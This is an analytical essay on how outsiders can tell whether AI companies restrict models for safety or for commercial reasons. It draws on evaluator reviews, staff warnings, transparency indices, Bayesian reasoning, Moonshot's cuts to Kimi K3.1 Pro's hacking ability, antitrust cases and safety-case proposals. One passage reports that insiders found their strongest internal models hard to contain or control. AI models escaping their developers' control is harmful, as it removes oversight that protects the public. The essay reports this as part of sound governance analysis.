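The difference matters because Anthropic's scaling policy reserves some of its strictest standards for models that can double the pace of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the November study and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed. Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

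The public sentence was consistent with the company's central estimate, which was below two, but it left out the company's doubt. This made a threshold look further away than Anthropic privately thought it might be. METR couldn't say whether someone chose the wording to avoid new obligations or just to keep the sentence simple. Nobody outside the company would have known to ask without access to the private version.

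### Two resignations and a warning from staff

Employees can speak without an invitation, including about decisions that no evaluator has agreed to study. *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads alignment science there, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, but considered current models low-risk.

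By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit too. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, which gives the second claim some support.

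On November 24, Axios reported that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, noted that the report drew on more than 20 insiders and that some feared executives would put profit before safety.

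OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company did not make the model safe, but that Anthropic might slow down or hold models back. It also said it had recently delayed the first stage of training for one model to strengthen safety. Less than a week later, it paused the general release of new advanced models.

Yicai also reported that some members of the public see such warnings as boastful marketing. That is harder to believe of staff who speak anonymously and accuse their own bosses of greed. Many of them also own shares, so they could lose money if their warnings delayed a product. But an employee can be sincere about the danger and still benefit when people think the company has built something extraordinary.

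### What an insider can know about motive

Employees can often establish what a company knew and when. A safety researcher can say what a test found, whether management saw the result before a launch, and whether the published account matches the one staff read. The person in charge of a company's safety reports could say what editors removed. These facts can expose a pretext. For example, if a company says it delayed a model because of a test, but the people who ran the test say the model passed, the company needs another explanation.

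Motive is harder to check, because large companies divide up the information. The researcher who runs a hacking test may never see the forecast for computing capacity, and the person who makes the forecast may not understand the test. Each might honestly believe that their own concern decided the outcome. Only the few people who took part in the decision can say how much each reason counted, and even they may disagree or misremember.

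The strongest testimony in the cases so far came from an insider, Ilya Sutskever, who explained why OpenAI kept GPT-4's details secret. His memo about Sam Altman was weaker evidence because it relied partly on a colleague's account. Anyone assessing an insider's claim should therefore check whether the insider witnessed the events described.

The warnings of late 2026 were mostly about the danger of the technology and how the companies handled it, and they didn't explain any particular restriction. They make it less likely that the companies invented their fears for publicity, since many of the people who knew the models best were afraid of them. However, the same employees worried that management would release too much for profit, the opposite of what critics alleged about GPT-2 and Mythos Preview.

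Former employees can have grievances, and current ones may keep quiet to avoid losing their jobs or shares. The law protects only some of those who speak up. Reporters can check anonymous sources against one another, as Axios could with more than 20, but readers can't ask the sources how they know.

### Scores for transparency and safety

Evaluators and employees usually know one or two companies well. Indices cover more companies in less depth, and they work mainly from public material.

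The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, scores developers on 100 indicators covering how a company builds a model, what the model can do, and how people use it. A company earns a point for each item it discloses adequately. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release.

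Two of the index's original indicators came close to covering companies' reasons. One was whether a company disclosed its procedure for deciding to release a model, and the other was whether it gave users a justification when it penalized them for breaking its rules. But a company could earn the first point by describing its procedure without saying why it released or withheld any particular model. The index rewards disclosure but cannot test whether a disclosed reason is true.

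The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts gives companies letter grades in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. The panel uses public documents and a voluntary survey of the companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C.

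OpenAI's answers to an earlier survey, published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), show the kind of evidence the panel receives. OpenAI was asked whether it had commissioned outside tests before releasing its model, who ran them and which risks they covered. It named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said the testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates, and that it published their findings "where possible and relevant". An expert can grade the amount of testing from that answer, but can't tell how the results affected the launch or who decided which findings were relevant.

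In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on whether they had kept their promises. They turned eight commitments from 2023 into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence of each. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies got zero. Some of them may have had good security but sound reasons not to describe it in public, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke its promise.

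None of the three grades a company on why it withheld, restricted or retired a product. The scorers could add that fairly easily by checking whether the company gave a reason, supported it with data and mentioned what it stood to gain. Anthropic would have done well on the first two for Mythos Preview and poorly on the third. A company could still get full marks for a well-documented reason that wasn't the real one, and the scorers wouldn't find out unless an evaluator or an employee had seen the internal record.

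## How can an outsider tell a safety reason from a business reason?

Most people will never see a company's internal records, so they have to judge its reasons by what it does. How strongly a restriction suggests that a model is dangerous depends mostly on how likely the company would have been to restrict a harmless one.

### What a restriction reveals

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, makes this precise. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose an outsider thinks a new model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. The company restricts 90 percent of its dangerous models. It also restricts 60 percent of its harmless ones for business reasons, such as a shortage of computers. The chance that a restricted model is dangerous is then:

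(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60 percent

The restriction raised the outsider's estimate only from 50 to 60 percent. If the company restricted 10 percent of its harmless models, the same calculation would give 0.45 / 0.50, or 90 percent.

This tells the outsider about the danger, but not yet about the company's reason. For that, suppose also that business reasons arise equally often for dangerous and harmless models, and that they always lead to a restriction. Out of 100 models, half of them dangerous, the two companies would act like this:

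| | Often restricts for business reasons | Rarely does |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models restricted | 45 | 45 |
| Harmless models restricted | 30 | 5 |
| Chance that a restricted model is dangerous | 60% | 90% |
| Restrictions the company would have imposed anyway | 60 of 75 | 10 of 50 |
| Restrictions in which danger made the difference | 15 of 75 (20%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

Most of the models the first company restricts are dangerous, but the danger changed its decision only one time in five. So a defender who points to the danger and a critic who thinks the company would have made the same decision anyway can both be right.

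The starting estimate matters too. If only 5 percent of models were dangerous, a model restricted by the second company would have just a 32 percent chance of being dangerous.

Nobody knows the real percentages for any AI company, because the companies have made too few of these decisions and outsiders rarely learn whether a withheld model was as dangerous as its maker feared. Still, the example shows that outsiders should look for behavior that would be much less likely if the company had only a business reason.

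### Costly signals and cheap talk

When a company restricts a model, it usually announces a reason. If it would cite safety whether or not the model was dangerous, the announcement gives outsiders no evidence of whether it is. Economists call this cheap talk, because any company can make such a statement without giving anything up.

A costly signal is an action that makes sense for someone whose claim is true but would be too burdensome for someone whose claim is false. The economist Michael Spence's classic example is a degree, from which an employer can infer something about a worker's ability if less able workers find it harder to earn.

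Lost sales alone don't show that a company withheld a model for safety. Suppose two companies each give up $100 million in sales by withholding a model. The first has idle computers, so it loses the money. The second is short of computers and uses them to sell $100 million worth of an older model instead. Both could truthfully announce the same lost sales, but the second company's decision is almost no evidence that the withheld model is dangerous.

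A company's later behavior can change the odds a lot. Suppose the first company in the table gets all the computers it needs but keeps its restriction in place, and suppose restrictions on dangerous models are three times as likely to last as those on harmless ones. The odds of danger rise from 3:2 to 9:2, a probability of about 82 percent. An outsider can keep multiplying the odds like this only if each piece of evidence is independent of the others. A blog post, an interview in which the chief executive repeats it, and a news story based on both should count as one piece of evidence.

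Talk also becomes less cheap when a company can be punished for lying, as it can in a share filing.

### What Kimi K3.1 Pro cost Moonshot

In October 2026, Moonshot, the Chinese lab that Anthropic had accused of distillation, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish, and disclosed that it had reduced the model's hacking ability. This was an unusually precise account of what a company had given up. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) described the decision in the context of fears that increasingly autonomous AI would lead to more hacking.

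Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the company's earlier Kimi K3 with much more training on practical tasks. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily during this training. Moonshot traced the increase to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later practice, so it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

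Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Each model got the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 percent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent and a rival open model from DeepSeek 85.7 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

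By these figures, Moonshot gave up a lead over a direct competitor, which a company that cared only about winning comparisons would not have done. But the cuts undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. All four percentages would also fit a test of just 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved. A larger test could produce the same figures, but if there were 21 tasks, Moonshot's model solved two fewer after the cuts, a difference that could easily be chance.

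It's also unclear how much business Moonshot lost. Most customers don't buy a model to write exploits, and on a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot may even have gained from the decision. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, as Constantin reports, so it had good reason to look responsible.

On December 8, the UK government's AI Security Institute published its own results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than earlier ones, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, whose hacking skills Anthropic had made available only to vetted partners since June. Neither model completed the hardest network. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level, and its developer, Moonshot, can't recall the weights.

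The cost therefore gives us some reason to think Moonshot was sincere, but no reason to think it did enough.

### Five more tests

Naming a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to invent a safety reason afterward. OpenAI had one for hacking ability before it slowed Astra. But companies choose their own thresholds, so they can set them where they expect to stop for commercial reasons, or word them loosely enough to decide later. Moonshot offered a principle instead of a number. Maier reports that it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that it placed K3.1 Pro behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. Outsiders can hold Moonshot to this principle at its next release. But the limit rises as competitors release models that are better at hacking, so Moonshot could publish more dangerous models every year without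 breaking it.

Consistency across products is harder to fake. A company that fears an ability should fear it in its most profitable product as well as its least profitable one. The comparison can mislead when the products have different users, since a tool for vetted security staff can reasonably do things that a free chatbot can't. A company can also apply a restriction consistently because it serves the company's commercial interest in every product, as Anthropic's blanket ban on building competing models does.

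Outsiders can also ask whether a less restrictive alternative would have prevented the same harm. For example, OpenAI could have given developers the summary of o1's reasoning that it gave ChatGPT users. But outsiders tend to underestimate how hard alternatives are to build. Anthropic's reason for hiding a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 was that a visible one would take longer to get right. Moonshot had fewer alternatives than a closed developer, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Moonshot could weaken the model itself or keep the weights private.

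If a company states what would make it lift a restriction, outsiders can later check whether it lifted the restriction once that condition was met. A restriction that continues after the company has met its own safety condition probably has another purpose. This check doesn't work if the condition is vague or if only the company can tell when it has been met. It is also inconclusive if the business reasons for the restriction change in the same weeks as the condition is met, as may have happened between Claude Mythos Preview and its successors.

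Finally, the company can provide evidence that others can examine. British and American government testers had already assessed Moonshot's previous model in July, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used a benchmark that measures whether a model can build a complete exploit from a known vulnerability, so nobody had to rely on Moonshot's own test. Once the weights of K3.1 Pro were public, anyone could test the released model too. But judging Moonshot's sincerity requires knowing how much ability it removed, and people can't check that without access to the original version. Even strong evidence of danger doesn't establish motive, since a company could withhold a dangerous model because it was too expensive to run.

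Companies can learn to pass all of these tests. If the public comes to treat sacrifices as evidence of a safety motive, for instance, companies will publicize sacrifices that do little harm to their business. An outsider should therefore give the most weight to behavior that began before anyone was looking for it.

### How courts have judged safety defenses

Judges have faced similar arguments for decades in antitrust cases, where defendants accused of harming competition often reply that they were protecting people. Judges have responded in quite different ways.

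The National Society of Professional Engineers banned competitive bidding in its code of ethics. The society admitted that the ban limited competition, but argued that pressure to charge less could lead engineers to cut costs by designing unsafe structures. The trial court rejected this defense without deciding whether the danger was real, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

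The U.S. Supreme Court held that the question was whether the agreement promoted or suppressed competition. IR Global's *Classic Antitrust Cases* quotes the Court's statement that the law does not allow judges to ask "whether competition is good or bad". The law review article *Rethinking the Rule of Reason* reads the decision as excluding every factor except the effect on competition. Whether the engineers were sincere did not affect the ruling.

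The U.S. Supreme Court did leave the society a way to protect the public, by asking the trial court to allow a narrower guideline aimed at deceptively low bids. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, also thought the Court had gone too far, because the case didn't require it to decide whether benefits other than competition could ever count when a profession regulates itself.

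Motive mattered much more in the lawsuit over Kodak's repair parts. Kodak sold photocopiers and microfilm equipment and also repaired them, competing with independent firms that were sometimes cheaper and better. In 1985 and 1986 it stopped selling those firms the parts they needed. They sued, and in 1992 the Supreme Court let the case go to trial. A jury awarded them damages that came to $71.8 million after tripling under antitrust law.

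Kodak gave seven business justifications, including quality control. This isn't quite a safety defense, but it has the same form, since the company was claiming to restrict others for the customer's benefit. In the Ninth Circuit's *Image Technical Services, Inc. v. Eastman Kodak Co* (1997), the appeals court found enough evidence for the jury to reject quality control as a pretext:

- Kodak adopted the policy only after an independent firm won a contract with the State of California.
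- It still let customers repair their own machines, although they could presumably botch a repair too.
- Customers could tell a breakdown caused by poor service from one caused by a bad part.
- Many customers preferred the independent firms.

Kodak also argued that it was protecting its intellectual property. The court presumed this reason was valid unless evidence showed it was a pretext. Only 65 of the thousands of parts in Kodak's equipment were patented, yet Kodak refused to sell any of the parts to the independent firms. Its parts manager testified that patents "did not cross [his] mind" when the policy began.

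The jury could look at timing, at whether Kodak treated similar cases alike, and at whether the restriction fitted the stated reason. Outsiders can apply the same tests to an AI company. But the judge had told jurors not to second-guess the wisdom of Kodak's business judgment. The repair firms won on this point by showing that the quality argument was false, not that Kodak could have protected quality with a milder restriction.

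The Ninth Circuit also held that a desire to compete doesn't prove pretext. Evidence about employees' thinking counts when it suggests that the stated reason "played no part" in the decision, which is hard to show. A challenge under this standard to OpenAI's safety reason for keeping GPT-4's details secret would probably fail, because Ilya Sutskever ranked safety below competition but didn't say it was irrelevant.

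Few later plaintiffs have benefited from the Kodak ruling (Gleklen, 2012, *The ISO Litigation Legacy of Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services*). Courts have since allowed manufacturers to refuse to sell parts to independent repair firms as long as equipment owners could buy them directly, and the Supreme Court has become more hostile to claims that a company must deal with its competitors.

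Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, had less success with a similar argument against Apple. It sued in 2020 over Apple's rule that iPhone users could install apps only from Apple's store. Apple defended the rule mainly on security and privacy grounds. Epic pointed out that Apple lets Mac owners install programs from elsewhere, and proposed a comparable system for phones. The trial judge in 2021 and the Ninth Circuit in 2023 accepted Apple's reasons as legitimate and found that Epic had not proved its alternative would protect users about as well without costing much more.

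Security counted in Apple's favor because it also promoted competition, by letting buyers who wanted a more tightly controlled phone choose an iPhone over an Android one. The engineers' rule, by contrast, had taken away their clients' choice.

The trial judge later became much less trusting of Apple. In 2025 she held the company in contempt for evading her order on links to outside payment systems, after internal documents contradicted reasons it had given in court.

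### Where the comparison with AI fails

Antitrust courts protect competition, while many safety restrictions on AI are supposed to protect people who aren't customers. Apple could argue that buyers wanted a more secure phone, but few people would pay extra for a chatbot because it refuses to help them hack someone else. A restriction can therefore be very good for the public without being good for competition.

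The Professional Engineers case also concerned an agreement among competitors. It would be highly relevant if AI companies agreed to withhold a class of models, even for excellent safety reasons, but it is much less relevant to one company restricting its own product. In the Kodak case, the company acted alone, but the repair firms had to show that it had monopoly power. Several companies sell frontier models, and a company without monopoly power can usually refuse a customer without a good reason.

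Kodak's claim was also easier to test, because people had been repairing copiers for years and customers could compare the results. An AI company that withholds a new model is acting on a forecast of harm. Kodak's parts manager testified only because there was a lawsuit, and someone reading a launch post has no such chance to question its writer under oath.

Legal scholars have applied antitrust law to AI safety, but mostly to ask whether developers may cooperate, as Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield did in the Yale Journal of Law and Technology in 2021. Using the pretext cases to judge one AI company's stated reason is not an established legal approach. The cases are more useful as examples of good evidence than for predicting how a court would rule.

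### Does the motive matter?

Perhaps outsiders should ask whether each decision was right, rather than why the company made it. If a model would have helped criminals attack hospitals, withholding it made patients safer, even if the company did so only to save money. A restriction that blocked useful research for no good reason still hurt researchers, even if the company sincerely meant it as a safety measure. Motives are also hard to discover, and a large company may not have a single one. The Supreme Court avoided this problem in the engineers' case by treating their motive as irrelevant.

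That seems correct for judging a decision after the fact, when the evidence about danger is available. But outsiders often have to judge before then, and they also have to decide how far to trust the company next time.

Knowing a company's motive helps outsiders predict what it will do when safety and profit diverge. If two companies withhold equally dangerous models, one because of the danger and the other because it lacks computers, the public is equally safe from both. But once each receives a large shipment of chips, only the first still has a reason to wait. An outsider who judged them only by their first decision would have expected them to behave alike.

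Delaney and colleagues used incentives to make this kind of prediction about safety research. They sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was about improving human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful. None was about the risks of many AI systems interacting, and one was about building small examples of deceptive AI for study. They didn't expect companies' incentives to work on either topic to grow much, so they thought progress might be slow without outside funding.

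The study counted only published work, and it made a forecast without testing whether incentives determine research. It also left out the companies' values. All three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but Delaney and colleagues found it unclear how those values would affect particular choices, and thought the companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew.

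An outsider can learn only so much from executives' motives, because a sincere executive can leave, change their mind, or give in to investors. A rule that the company can't easily change may predict its behavior better than its leaders' intentions do. But most of the rules leave room for judgment, and motive will influence those judgments.

### What a checkable explanation would contain

Two proposals from 2024 describe documents that would give outsiders more to check. The documents would make it harder for a company to maintain a false reason, although neither proposal was designed to reveal motives.

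Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, recommend a method from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step, with evidence, why a system's risks are acceptable for a particular use. Someone else reviews the document, and it then goes to whoever makes the decision. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. The document has four parts:

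- **Objectives** define what counts as safe enough. In the paper's illustration, the developer must show that the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million per year.
- **Arguments** explain why the system meets the objectives, for example because it isn't capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried.
- **Evidence** supports each step, through test results, expert opinions and outside attempts to make the model misbehave.
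- **Scope** sets out the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are on. The illustration allows for a year of improvements in how people use the model, after which the developer must write a new case.

A safety case supports a decision to go ahead. To explain a restriction, a company could instead publish the step at which the argument failed. "We could not show that our safeguards would stop a skilled attacker" is much more useful than "We are acting out of caution," because readers learn what would have to change. They can also check whether the reason fits the restriction. For example, a failure in the argument about safeguards would not explain why trusted customers can't use the model for harmless work.

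Critics of safety cases in other industries argue that these documents create false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. They also concede that nobody yet knows how to make a reliable case for much more dangerous models. No existing test of an AI model can measure a probability of one in ten million, but a company could easily write a long and impressive document around such a precise-looking number.

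In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) focus on who gets a model and in what form. They found companies' decisions about this "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical support". For example, OpenAI's framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for trust.

One proposal is a grid. The rows are groups of users: governments, trusted auditors and partners, researchers, and the public. The columns are kinds of access, from a chat window to downloading the weights. In each box, the company records whether the evidence supports giving access, supports refusing it, or is too weak to decide. It also commits in advance to when it will grant or withdraw access. When it makes a decision, it reports the tests, the risks and benefits, and the circumstances that would change the decision.

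Such a grid would make odd combinations stand out. Anthropic would have had to explain why the public couldn't use Mythos Preview and why approved partners couldn't use it for ordinary programming.

Suppose a company withholds a model because of its hacking ability. The company's explanation might include the following points, which combine the two proposals and add what they leave out. The figures are invented.

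- **The danger.** Criminals could use the model to break into hospital networks that they can't break into now.
- **The deciding result.** It completed six of ten simulated attacks. The company's limit, published six months earlier, was three.
- **The alternative it tried.** Testers got past the safeguards in 40 hours, and the company requires them to hold for 500.
- **Who still gets access.** Twenty hospital security teams can use the model, and any other team that meets the published criteria can apply.
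- **When the restriction ends.** The company will lift it when the safeguards pass the test, and will publish a review in three months in any case.
- **The commercial effect.** A general release would have taken a fifth of the company's computing capacity, which was already nearly full.
- **Who has checked.** An outside evaluator saw the test results and the capacity forecast.

The four parts of a safety case leave out the commercial effect, and so does the report that Kembery and Reed want. A company might resist including it because readers would suspect that the shortage was the real reason. But they will suspect that anyway, and an honest figure lets them see how large the business motive might have been.

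An explanation like this could still mislead, because every line could be true of a company that cared only about its computers. But it makes several specific claims that an evaluator, an employee or later events could contradict, while a general appeal to safety makes almost none. By Bayes' rule, the explanation is some evidence of a safety reason, because a company with only a business reason would find it harder to produce.

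### The risks of disclosing too much

A detailed explanation can help the people the company wants to stop. If it describes how testers got past a safeguard, others can copy them. Delaney and colleagues give this as a good reason to leave some safety research unpublished. Even a score can help an attacker. Moonshot's published results told criminals roughly how good its free model would be at writing exploits, though they could have found out by trying it.

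Competitors can also learn from an explanation, which was the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions in METR's study. They could use a forecast of computing capacity, for example, to see when a company is weak. Another risk is that a company will train its models to score just below a published threshold, or choose tests on which the models do badly.

Candor can also bring lawsuits and bad headlines. If only candid companies pay this price, the rest will learn to say little.

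Most of these problems concern particular details. In the invented example, the company could publish everything on the list without revealing how the attacks worked or how testers beat the safeguards. It could give the computing figure as a range. Kembery and Reed suggest keeping the full policy inside the company, publishing a summary online and giving governments a short memo. An evaluator could then confirm that the summary matches the full text.

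A company could also publish a hash of its full reasoning on the day of the decision, as Anthropic did with unfixed software flaws. If it later released the reasoning, anyone could check whether it had been rewritten. Publishing the hash would take almost no effort and reveal nothing useful to an attacker, though it wouldn't prove that the original reasons were honest.

Too much disclosure can also make a company's reasons harder to check. Few people will read a very long safety case, and the rest may take its length as a sign of rigor. Kembery and Reed worry that access policies could reduce support for legislation without making decisions any more responsible. A one-page explanation with a threshold, a result and a cost would be easier to check than 300 pages that the reader has to search for them.
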